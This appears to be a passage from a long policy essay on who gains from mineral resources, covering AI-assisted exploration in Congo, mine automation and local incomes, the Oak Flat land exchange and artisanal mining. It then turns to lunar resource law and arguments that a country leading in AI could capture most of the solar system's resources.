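Much of the data these models use comes from governments, which pay for national surveys and usually require companies to hand over their drilling results. Western Australia, for example, generally publishes company reports after five years. The delay gives the company that paid for the work a head start, and publication then lets others learn from the results, including those from holes where it found nothing.

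Congo's records are harder to use. Belgian companies and officials surveyed the country under colonial rule, and many of the survey papers are in the AfricaMuseum near Brussels. Under its 2025 agreement, KoBold was to digitise geological records there and make them public through Congo's geological service. According to press reports in early 2026, the museum refused to give a private company privileged access and said that a European-funded project was already digitising the papers.

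Publishing the records for free would keep KoBold from having them to itself, but the company would still gain more from them than a Congolese geologist without its software. It might file for the best ground within days, since Congo gives exploration permits to the first qualified applicant. A government could avoid this by closing the area to new applications, publishing the data and auctioning permits several months later. Bidders would then have time to study the records, and the state would collect some of what the information is worth.

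### Mines with fewer people in them

Rock gets hotter with depth, typically by about 25°C per kilometre, though much less in some places and more in others. At Resolution Copper, a planned mine in Arizona, the rock about two kilometres down is around 80°C. South Africa's deepest gold mines pump ice slurry underground so that people can work.

Operators on the surface can already drive underground loaders and drills by remote control. They can send a machine into a freshly blasted tunnel before the fumes clear, or under a roof that might fall. An electric machine also needs less fresh air and cooling than a crew with diesel equipment. But mechanics still have to go in to repair many of the machines that break down, so a mine can rarely do without cooling altogether.

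Automation also affects what people near a mine earn. *Mining a Mirage?* (2016), a report by Aaron Cosbey and colleagues for the International Institute for Sustainable Development and two partners, warned that drilling, blasting and driving jobs were likely to be among the first to go. It estimated that these jobs made up more than 70% of employment in mines. The jobs that replace them need more training and can be far away. Rio Tinto runs its driverless trucks in Western Australia from an office in Perth, about 1,500 km from some of the pits.

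A mine's local wages and purchases can matter more to nearby households than the taxes it pays. In a 2013 study of a Peruvian gold mine, Fernando Aragón and Juan Pablo Rud found that when the mine's local spending rose by 10%, real incomes around it rose by 1.7%. They found no clear gain from the extra revenue local governments received.

Suppose a mine has 3,000 workers who each earn $10,000 a year. If automation replaces half of them, households lose $15 million a year in pay, of which perhaps $3 million would have gone in income tax. If the company saves the whole $15 million and pays 30% tax on it, the government collects $4.5 million instead. The national treasury gains $1.5 million a year, while the mining town loses $12 million in take-home pay. If the ore is too deep and hot for a conventional mine, automation doesn't cause this loss, because those jobs would never have existed. KoBold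 has already hired hundreds of Zambians, from software engineers to underground drillers, according to Skillings, a mining trade publication.

### Oak Flat

Resolution Copper, owned by Rio Tinto and BHP, wants to mine beneath Oak Flat, about 60 miles east of Phoenix. The Durango Herald reports that the San Carlos Apache and other Native peoples have used the place for centuries for ceremonies, prayer and gathering medicinal plants. Despite this prior use, they do not hold title to the land, because the United States made it part of a national forest.

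The company plans to use block caving, a method that suits automation. Miners cut away the rock under an ore body so that the ore collapses under its own weight, then draw it out from below. The ground above also sinks, and the Forest Service expects a crater about 1.8 miles wide and up to 1,100 feet deep.

President Eisenhower closed Oak Flat to mining in 1955. In 2014 Senator John McCain put a provision into a defence bill that let the government swap 2,422 acres of the forest for land the company owned (Cronkite News (2026)). The law required officials to consult the tribes and look for ways to reduce the harm, but it did not require the tribes' consent.

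In *Arizona Mining Reform Coalition v. United States Forest Service*, federal appeals judges Smith and Rawlinson (2026) disagreed about how the government had priced the land. Resolution already held mining claims over the part with most of the copper, about 35 billion pounds. The government's appraisal left that copper out and valued this part at about $2 million. It valued a neighbouring part, with 5 billion pounds of copper and no claims, at $22 million, including $17.5 million for the copper. At the same rate per pound, the copper under the claims would have added about $122 million.

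Smith, writing for the majority, called the American system "finders keepers" and reasoned that Resolution should not have to pay for copper it already had the exclusive right to mine. Rawlinson answered that the company had never paid the government for that right. She argued that a claim gave it less than full ownership and that a private seller would have charged for the minerals.

The majority refused to block the exchange, and the government transferred the land the same day, 13 March 2026. The land included 740 acres of the Oak Flat Historic District (Northey and King, 2026, *Feds complete swap of Apache holy site to copper miners*). The judges acknowledged "grave harms to Native religious practice" (Eos) but held that Congress had chosen to transfer the land. An earlier six-to-five ruling had rejected the argument that the exchange violated Apache religious freedom.

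On 29 September the appeals court declined to rehear the case (Krol, 2026, in *9th Circuit rejects Oak Flat rehearing*). Five judges dissented, and Chief Judge Mary Murguia called the March decision a "tragic error". The main lawsuit, over the environmental review, continues in a lower court, according to the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the plaintiffs (*Appeals Court Declines to Reconsider Oak Flat Land Transfer*, 2026). A win for the plaintiffs could still undo the exchange, or it might lead only to a new study.

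Resolution owns Oak Flat in the meantime. It must keep the campground open to the public and the tribes as long as that is safe. In November, Rio Tinto approved another $144 million for the project (Jamasmie, 2026, in *Rio Tinto injects $144M into Resolution Copper after Arizona land battle win*).

### Artisanal miners in Congo

Artisanal miners dig with hand tools and sell what they find to traders. An estimated 100,000 to 200,000 people work this way in southern Congo's copper and cobalt belt, and at times they have produced a fifth or more of the country's cobalt. Congolese law lets them dig only in zones that the government sets aside. Industrial permits already cover most of the best ground, and many of these zones have little ore near the surface, so thousands dig on company land, where the law treats them as trespassers.

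Residents of Kasulo, a neighbourhood of the mining city of Kolwezi, found cobalt under their houses in 2014 and dug hundreds of pits. In 2017 the provincial government moved several hundred families out, fenced off an area and gave a Chinese-owned company the exclusive right to buy the ore. In June 2019 a pit wall collapsed at a Kolwezi mine controlled by the Swiss company Glencore, killing at least 43 artisanal miners. The army then cleared diggers from company sites in the region.

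Companies have good reason to keep diggers out, since they could be blamed for deaths and child labour on their land. But an industrial mine may not replace the income that digging brought in. In a 2020 study of gold mining in Burkina Faso, Rémi Bazillier and Victoire Girard found that households near artisanal mines spent more when the gold price rose, while opening an industrial mine had no such effect on households nearby. Their evidence comes from another country and metal, but the likely reason is that artisanal mining employs far more people for each tonne, which is also true in Congo.

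Hand-diggers can't reach ore much deeper than about 30 metres, so in principle they could work the top of a deposit while a company mined the rest. At Mutoshi, near Kolwezi, the company Chemaf tried something similar from 2018. It fenced off part of its concession, stripped the surface with excavators and let about 5,000 registered miners dig there in shallower, safer pits. The miners had to sell their ore through the project, which gave them little power over the price. Chemaf closed the site to them in 2020, during the pandemic, and they had no right to stay. People dig tin and coltan by hand around Manono, where KoBold is exploring, and they could face the same problem if KoBold finds a deposit.

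### Consent, money and information

Free, prior and informed consent means that a community can accept or reject a project before it starts, without pressure and knowing what it involves. The United Nations adopted this standard for Indigenous peoples in 2007, but its declaration isn't binding, and many governments interpret it as only a duty to consult. At Oak Flat, officials met the tribes repeatedly and rewrote their environmental study, but these consultations couldn't stop the land exchange because Congress had already ordered it.

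In Australia's Northern Territory, Aboriginal owners can refuse exploration on their land, and a refusal normally lasts five years. If they agree to exploration, they can't later veto the mine. This protects the company's investment, but it means the owners have to decide before anyone drills, when they know least about the ore. AI could make their position worse if the company's software has already identified a likely deposit.

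Critics object that a veto lets a small group withhold metal that many other people need. Communities also disagree internally and with their neighbours. Several Arizona towns near Oak Flat, including Superior, supported Resolution in court. Many artisanal miners in Kolwezi moved there for work and do not count as an Indigenous people with ancestral land, so a consent rule based on ancestry would give them no say. They need secure permits to dig or compensation for lost work.

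Royalties and state shares can spread the benefits more widely, though they can't replace a sacred site. The table shows what the state might receive from a mine like Mingomba, under the royalty scale Zambia introduced in 2023, if copper cost $6,000 a tonne to produce.

| Copper price per tonne | Royalty | Company tax at 30% | 20% share of remaining profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13,000 | $299m | $540m | $252m |
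| $7,000 | $119m | $54m | $25m |

The state's share pays well when prices are high but very little when they are low. The state may also have to contribute 20% of the construction cost, around $500 million, unless its partner agrees to cover it. A royalty brings in money from the first tonne and needs less auditing than a profit tax like Norway's. But a shareholder can demand to see the accounts, which helps a government check what the company reports.

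Nearby residents benefit only if some of the money reaches them. Congo's 2018 mining code assigns 15% of royalties to the local authority and requires companies to spend at least 0.3% of their sales on community projects. With a 3.5% royalty and annual sales of $3.9 billion, these would total about $32 million a year, slightly more than the whole payroll in the automation example. The money would make up for many lost jobs if local officials spent it well, though Peru's experience suggests this is hard to count on.

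A duty to disclose survey results would help landowners before they sign anything, but if companies had to reveal every result before buying land, they would do fewer surveys, as Kronman argued. The law could instead let them keep the results secret but require them to pay the seller a share of the profits if they open a mine within, say, 20 years. The Hendrie estate negotiated such a share, but most landowners would need the law to provide it. Governments have more bargaining power than a single landowner and, before negotiating the terms of a mine, can require explorers to hand over their data.

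## The Moon, the solar system and the country that leads in AI

A company that finds ore on land has to deal with whoever owns the ground or the minerals, but on the Moon neither has an owner. About 118 countries, including all five that have landed working spacecraft there, have joined a treaty under which no country may own any part of the Moon. But the treaty is vague about who owns what a miner digs up and how long anyone may occupy the best sites.

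The same gaps apply to asteroids and to the sunlight that misses the Earth. If AI and robots make it cheap to build in space, those resources could become worth far more than the Moon, and a country that led in AI for only a few years might take most of them.

### What the treaties leave open

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate any part of space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Article I allows every country to explore and use the Moon, with free access to all areas of it. The treaty has no rule on who owns ice once somebody has dug it up. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2016), the astronomer Martin Elvis described the text as a quick compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted space to remain common property, and the United States, which wanted to be able to exploit it.

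Supporters of mining compare it to fishing, since nobody owns the high seas but a crew owns its catch. Critics answer that lunar ice, unlike fish, does not replenish itself, so a company that removes all the ice from a crater takes most of the crater's value.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have filled the gap. It makes the Moon's resources common heritage, like the minerals of the deep seabed, and commits its members to setting up an international system for managing them when mining is about to become feasible. Fewer than 20 countries belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China never joined.

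Some national laws, by contrast, allow private ownership of resources extracted in space. In 2015 the US Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which lets American citizens and companies own and sell what they extract there. *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities* (Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková, 2026) notes that the act also ruled out any American claim to own a celestial body. A company can therefore own ice it extracts from a crater without owning the crater itself. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan followed. An American executive order of 2020 added that the United States does not view outer space as a global commons.

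Later that year the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon. More than 60 countries have now signed, but not China or Russia. The signatories agree that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They may also announce safety zones, areas around their operations where someone else's activity could cause harmful interference. Others are supposed to give notice and coordinate before they enter. A zone should be no larger than the operation needs and should end when the operation does, and it must not deny free access. However, the accords set no maximum size or duration, so a mine that ran for forty years could keep its safety zone the whole time.

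### The sunlit peaks

The Moon's surface covers 38 million square kilometres, but the best sites take up very little of it. Because the Moon's axis tilts by only about 1.5°, the Sun stays close to the horizon at the poles, and a few high ridges and crater rims get light nearly all the time. Most other places have nights that last two weeks. Some craters near the sunlit ridges have been dark for billions of years and contain ice, which a base could turn into drinking water, oxygen and rocket fuel.

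*The Peaks of Eternal Light* (Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski, 2016) puts the combined area of the Moon's sunlit peaks at about one square kilometre, so a single country or company could occupy all of it. *Concentrated Lunar Resources* (Elvis, Krolikowski and Milligan, 2021) puts the area at a few square kilometres and finds that most kinds of valuable lunar site have fewer than ten key locations.

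The 2016 paper explains how a country could keep others off a peak without claiming to own it. The country would string a wire at least 100 metres long on posts along a sunlit ridge and use it as a radio telescope to observe the Sun continuously. Any equipment nearby would drown out the signal, and a passing rover might knock over the posts. Under Article XII of the treaty, countries must open their lunar installations to one another's representatives, but visitors have to give notice and avoid interfering with normal operations. Any visit to this telescope would interfere, so its operator could keep other countries off the whole ridge by asking them to obey the treaty.

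Other countries could ask for consultations under Article IX, but the treaty provides no way to settle the dispute if those fail. They could also invoke Article I, which, as The Space Review points out, guarantees free access to the peaks as much as to anywhere else. Each side would have a reasonable argument, and no court could hear the case unless both agreed.

A power station could exclude rivals even without a legal argument. With the Sun no more than 1.5° above the horizon, a solar panel 10 metres high on level ground casts a shadow at least 380 metres long. The shadow sweeps around the panel once a month as the Sun circles the horizon. Anyone who came later would have to build beyond the shadow or build higher. But taller towers would catch sunlight over a wider area, which might make the peaks less scarce, and Elvis and his colleagues think the Moon's low gravity may allow towers a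 kilometre high.

Nuclear reactors would also make the peaks less valuable, though they could lead to new exclusion zones. In August 2025 NASA's acting head ordered the agency to prepare a reactor for the Moon by 2030, and warned that the first country to put one there might declare an area around it off limits.

Astronomers have a similar worry about the Moon's far side, which is shielded from Earth's radio noise. They would like to build an antenna array about 200 km wide there to study the universe as it was before the first stars formed. Only six areas are large and smooth enough. One of them, Mare Moscoviense, also has one of the Moon's richest known concentrations of helium-3, a possible fuel for fusion reactors that do not yet exist. *The limits of cosmology* (2025) warns of strong competition for lunar sites and a lack of coordination over them.

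Many people already have a relationship with the Moon, even though nobody lives there. Before a private American lander took off in January 2024 with human ashes on board, the Navajo Nation objected that the Moon is sacred and asked for a delay. The launch went ahead, though the lander never reached the Moon. The Navajo had no more legal standing to stop the launch than astronomers had to protect a dark sky.

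### Flights and talks in 2026

In 2026, Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon on a ten-day flight. *Today's space race could turn fatal* (Steer, 2026) calls the mission an impressive scientific feat but argues that its importance was mainly geopolitical. The United States wants to build a base near the Moon's south pole. China aims to land astronauts by 2030 and plans to build a research station with Russia in the same region.

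Governments have been discussing rules for space resources in a United Nations working group since 2021. The group's chair says it hopes to agree on a set of recommended principles by 2027, in an April 2026 transcript, the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. An earlier draft, UNOOSA's *Updated Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities*, separates the concepts that members broadly seemed to share from possible additions. The group scheduled the first of six planned meetings for 24 September, according to *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026).

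Any of the parent committee's 110 members can block a decision. *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) says that the committee could not adopt a report on its own June session. In one dispute, the United States wanted to replace "developing countries" with "countries in special situations", and China and several others refused. The wording matters because the treaties on the seabed and the Moon single out developing countries when they describe who should benefit.

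Even if the working group succeeds, its principles will not be binding. In another United Nations transcript from the April session, a delegation announces a return to the Moon "this time to stay" and opposes any further binding agreements. A country that expects to arrive early has good reason to prefer the present treaty, just as better-equipped users of an open-access resource have reason to resist restrictions on it.

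### How a temporary lead could become permanent

The Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Collectors in space could capture much more, and factories and computers there could use it. SpaceX's planned data centres in orbit would use a tiny fraction of the Sun's output.

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers who might end up with this energy. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI, and Davidson calls it speculative. He asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the others through economic growth alone, without military action.

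His argument starts with AI and robots that can do nearly all human work. An economy normally has to wait for its workforce to grow, but this one could use its output to build more workers. The extra workers would produce more output, which would go into building still more workers, so growth would keep speeding up.

When growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, a small lead can become a large one. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, and each country's growth rate is proportional to its output, as in Davidson's charts. When the larger country's output has doubled to 120, the smaller one's has reached 60. When the larger country reaches 600, the smaller one has only 100. The leader's share of their combined output has risen from 60% to 86%. If both had grown at the same constant rate, it would still be 60%.

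This lead might not last, because the leader would eventually run out of technologies to invent and the others would catch up by copying. But Davidson argues that the leader could take the solar system's resources while it was still ahead.

A country can make a temporary lead permanent even if it takes space resources only in proportion to its output. For example, a country with 90% of world output might take 90% of the resources in space, and these might come to support an economy a thousand times the size of the Earth's. If other countries then caught up completely in technology and produced half of everything made on Earth, the early leader would still have about 90% of total output, because the Earth would account for only about a thousandth of it.

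This claim also applies to smaller leads, but a smaller lead does not give a country dominance. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it took a quarter of the solar system, it would secure a quarter of the future economy, and the rest of the world would have three times as much.

Davidson also claims that taking space resources could widen the lead, but only if the contest favours the leader disproportionately. He thinks this is plausible but leaves the question open.

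### How much of the solar system would a leader get?

A formula that economists use for contests makes the second claim more precise. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured a contest like this one. If the leader has 60% of world output and its rivals together have 40%, the leader's share of space resources is

share = 0.6ᵏ / (0.6ᵏ + 0.4ᵏ)

The number *k* measures how strongly the contest rewards being bigger. At *k* = 1, each side gets resources in proportion to its output.

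| *k* | Leader with 60% of output gets | Leader with 90% of output gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 75% |
| 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | 69% | 99% |
| 3 | 77% | 99.9% |
| 5.4 | 90% | More than 99.99% |

A country with 60% of output gets more than 90% of the resources only if *k* is above about 5.4. At that level, one and a half times its rivals' output brings it nine times as many resources. The formula also assumes that both sides put the same share of their output into the contest, but rivals that care more about space can make up for a smaller economy by spending a larger share of it. If the leader spent 10% of its output on space and its rivals spent 15%, both sides would spend the same amount and split the resources evenly, whatever the value of *k*.

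The size of the solar system should keep *k* low, because two mining companies can work on different asteroids without getting in each other's way. A shortage of good sites, as on the lunar peaks, would raise *k*, and so would an early start if the equipment can copy itself.

A second illustration shows why the speed of copying matters. Two countries send identical self-copying factories to the asteroids, one a year before the other. Both expand at the same rate until they have used up all the material.

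| Time for the factories to double | Share for the country that started a year earlier |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 53% |
| 1 year | 67% |
| 3 months | 94% |
| 1 month | 99.98% |

In a 2013 plan for surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg assumed that each collector would take five years to build. A year's head start would hardly matter if the number of collectors doubled every five years, but if it doubled every month, the second country would get almost nothing. Collectors close to the Sun also shade those farther out, so a latecomer could build inside the leader's ring, as long as its equipment could withstand the heat.

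### Would other countries fall behind?

Davidson thinks the strongest objection to his growth argument is that laggards can copy technology. AI would be worth most when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. American companies would therefore want to sell their AI abroad. The AI might teach workers in Germany to turn a car plant into a robot factory, and the robots would then be in Germany, where the government could tax them. To prevent this, the leading country would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales. Davidson thinks the most likely case is a group of democracies shutting out authoritarian rivals, as they already partly do with AI chips. He also worries that a small group could seize power in one country and then use it to outgrow the rest.

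One reader replied that copying would be too slow. If AI made the leader's research a hundred times faster, human engineers abroad would still need months to take a new machine apart and understand it, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson answered that the engineers would have their own AI, perhaps bought from the leader. The reader expected the leader to keep its best systems for itself. They disagreed mostly about whether other countries could get nearly equal AI during the few months or years that mattered.

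Trade also helps the laggards because, if the rest of the world trades freely, it forms a single economy that will outgrow any country with less than half of world output. Davidson thinks AI could lift the United States above half, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Even then, no country can make advanced chips alone. He suggests that if trade stopped suddenly, every country's output might fall by two-thirds for a while. A foreign supplier that the leader could not replace quickly, such as the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, could demand a large share of the gains.

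A group of countries could also pass the halfway mark together, but its members would have reason to distrust each other. If 51 of 100 equal countries outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. A country that foresaw this might prefer a rule under which no country outgrows another.

Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company with $1 trillion of factories and robots would need about nine doublings to overtake the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital elsewhere, which would take nine months if its equipment doubled every month. He considers this "strikingly plausible" but unlikely, partly because governments would have strong reasons to intervene. However, a company would find it easier than a country to turn down sales that helped its rivals.

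### Could the leader keep what it took?

The leader's rivals might use force. Another reader objected that a larger economy does not let a country dominate a rival that has nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia. Davidson replied that a big enough technological lead might eventually let a country disable its rivals' weapons, though he agreed that his essay should have addressed the problem.

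A space industry would be easiest to stop at the beginning, while it still depended on launch sites and supplies on Earth, but that is also when it would look least threatening. In a paper published by Forethought, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that clear international law would help, because other countries would be more likely to intervene in time if a grab for resources plainly broke the rules. Intervening would also be dangerous. RAND, which studied military first moves in space, recommends more research on how such moves would affect American forces and how rivals would respond.

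Guarding claims in space also costs money. The asteroid belt has more than a million asteroids over a kilometre across, spread all the way around the Sun. By Demsetz's reasoning, a country would exclude others only where the gain was worth the cost of patrols. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect whole star systems to be easier to defend than to attack, which would let the first arrivals keep them. If defenders also had the advantage within the solar system, a small country could hold its asteroids as securely as a large one, so arriving early would matter more than being big.

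MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Russia as a precedent, since it used better weapons to expand its territory about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and still benefits from that land. The example supports the idea that a country can keep territory after losing the advantage that won it. It is less convincing as evidence that territory leads to dominance, because Russia has more land than any other country but produces only a small share of the world's output.

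This is urgent only if growth becomes very fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that humanity could use a hundred times as much energy as it does today by covering less than 2% of the oceans or deserts with solar panels. Energy use would take about 156 years to rise a hundredfold if it grew 3% a year, and less than seven if it doubled every year. Davidson guesses that robots and factories would double in about a year soon after AI became able to do nearly all human work, but he acknowledges that most economists do not expect such AI to speed up growth much. Mines, power stations and launch sites take time to build and test, and nobody has yet built a factory that can copy itself.

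### Proposals to share or delay claims

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes delaying large-scale use of space resources until people have had time to decide how to divide them. Governments could ban some uses or require approval from several countries before anyone makes a claim. They could also agree now on limits that take effect later, for instance once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

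Such a limit is easier to accept today because nobody would lose anything by it yet. But it would have to define carefully what counts as the space economy. One per cent of world output is a little over $1 trillion, and the space economy is already about $600 billion by broad industry estimates, which include satellite television and navigation devices. The limit could also take effect too late. A space economy that doubled every year would grow from 1% of the Earth's present output to 100% in less than seven years, about as long as the UN working group will have spent on its non-binding principles. Governments would therefore have to settle the rules before the space economy reached the threshold.

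MacAskill also suggests that new space laws should expire after perhaps 20 years unless governments renew them. He cites Intelsat, whose founders began with temporary agreements and negotiated permanent ones later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. An expiry date would help less if one country had occupied the best resources by then, because it could refuse to renew the limits.

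Elvis and colleagues propose fixed-term licences for the lunar peaks, so that the first arrival could not hold a peak forever. The licences might be combined with payments to countries that cannot reach the Moon. Critics of the payments would say that a country without a space programme loses nothing when somebody else occupies a peak, much as Nozick's reading of Locke would suggest. Elvis and colleagues answer that this is hard to reconcile with the Outer Space Treaty, which calls exploring and using the Moon "the province of all mankind". They also see a risk that the strongest countries would control whatever body issued the licences. A public register such as the Lunar Ledger, which Open Lunar Foundation's *2026, LSC, CRP, Lunar Policy Platform UNCOPUOS* (2026) promotes, would need much less agreement, but it would record who was where without deciding who had priority.

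Sharing could suit the likely leader too, as long as it was still unsure of winning. MacAskill argues that a guaranteed 80% of a huge gain is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. His point is about sharing the benefits of advanced AI, but it applies equally to space. A leader could promise a great deal by giving up a small share. If the space economy grew to a thousand times the size of today's world economy, a 10% levy would be worth a hundred times everything the world now produces. The levy would make other countries rich, but they would have no control over what the leader did with the other 90% and no obvious way to make it keep paying.

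Any delay also postpones whatever people would have gained from the resources, and it benefits a country that cheats or never signs. A deep-space factory would be harder to inspect than a mine on land. MacAskill admits that the governments and companies involved do not seriously discuss proposals like his, presumably because they think rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely in the next few decades.

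He thinks small additions to new laws might be easier to win, such as a clause that makes any claim beyond the solar system depend on international agreement. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* also suggests that governments may find it easiest to agree on questions that are not yet urgent. No country plans to settle another star system, so none would have to give anything up by accepting the clause. But a country that could reach other stars first might also be strong enough to ignore it.
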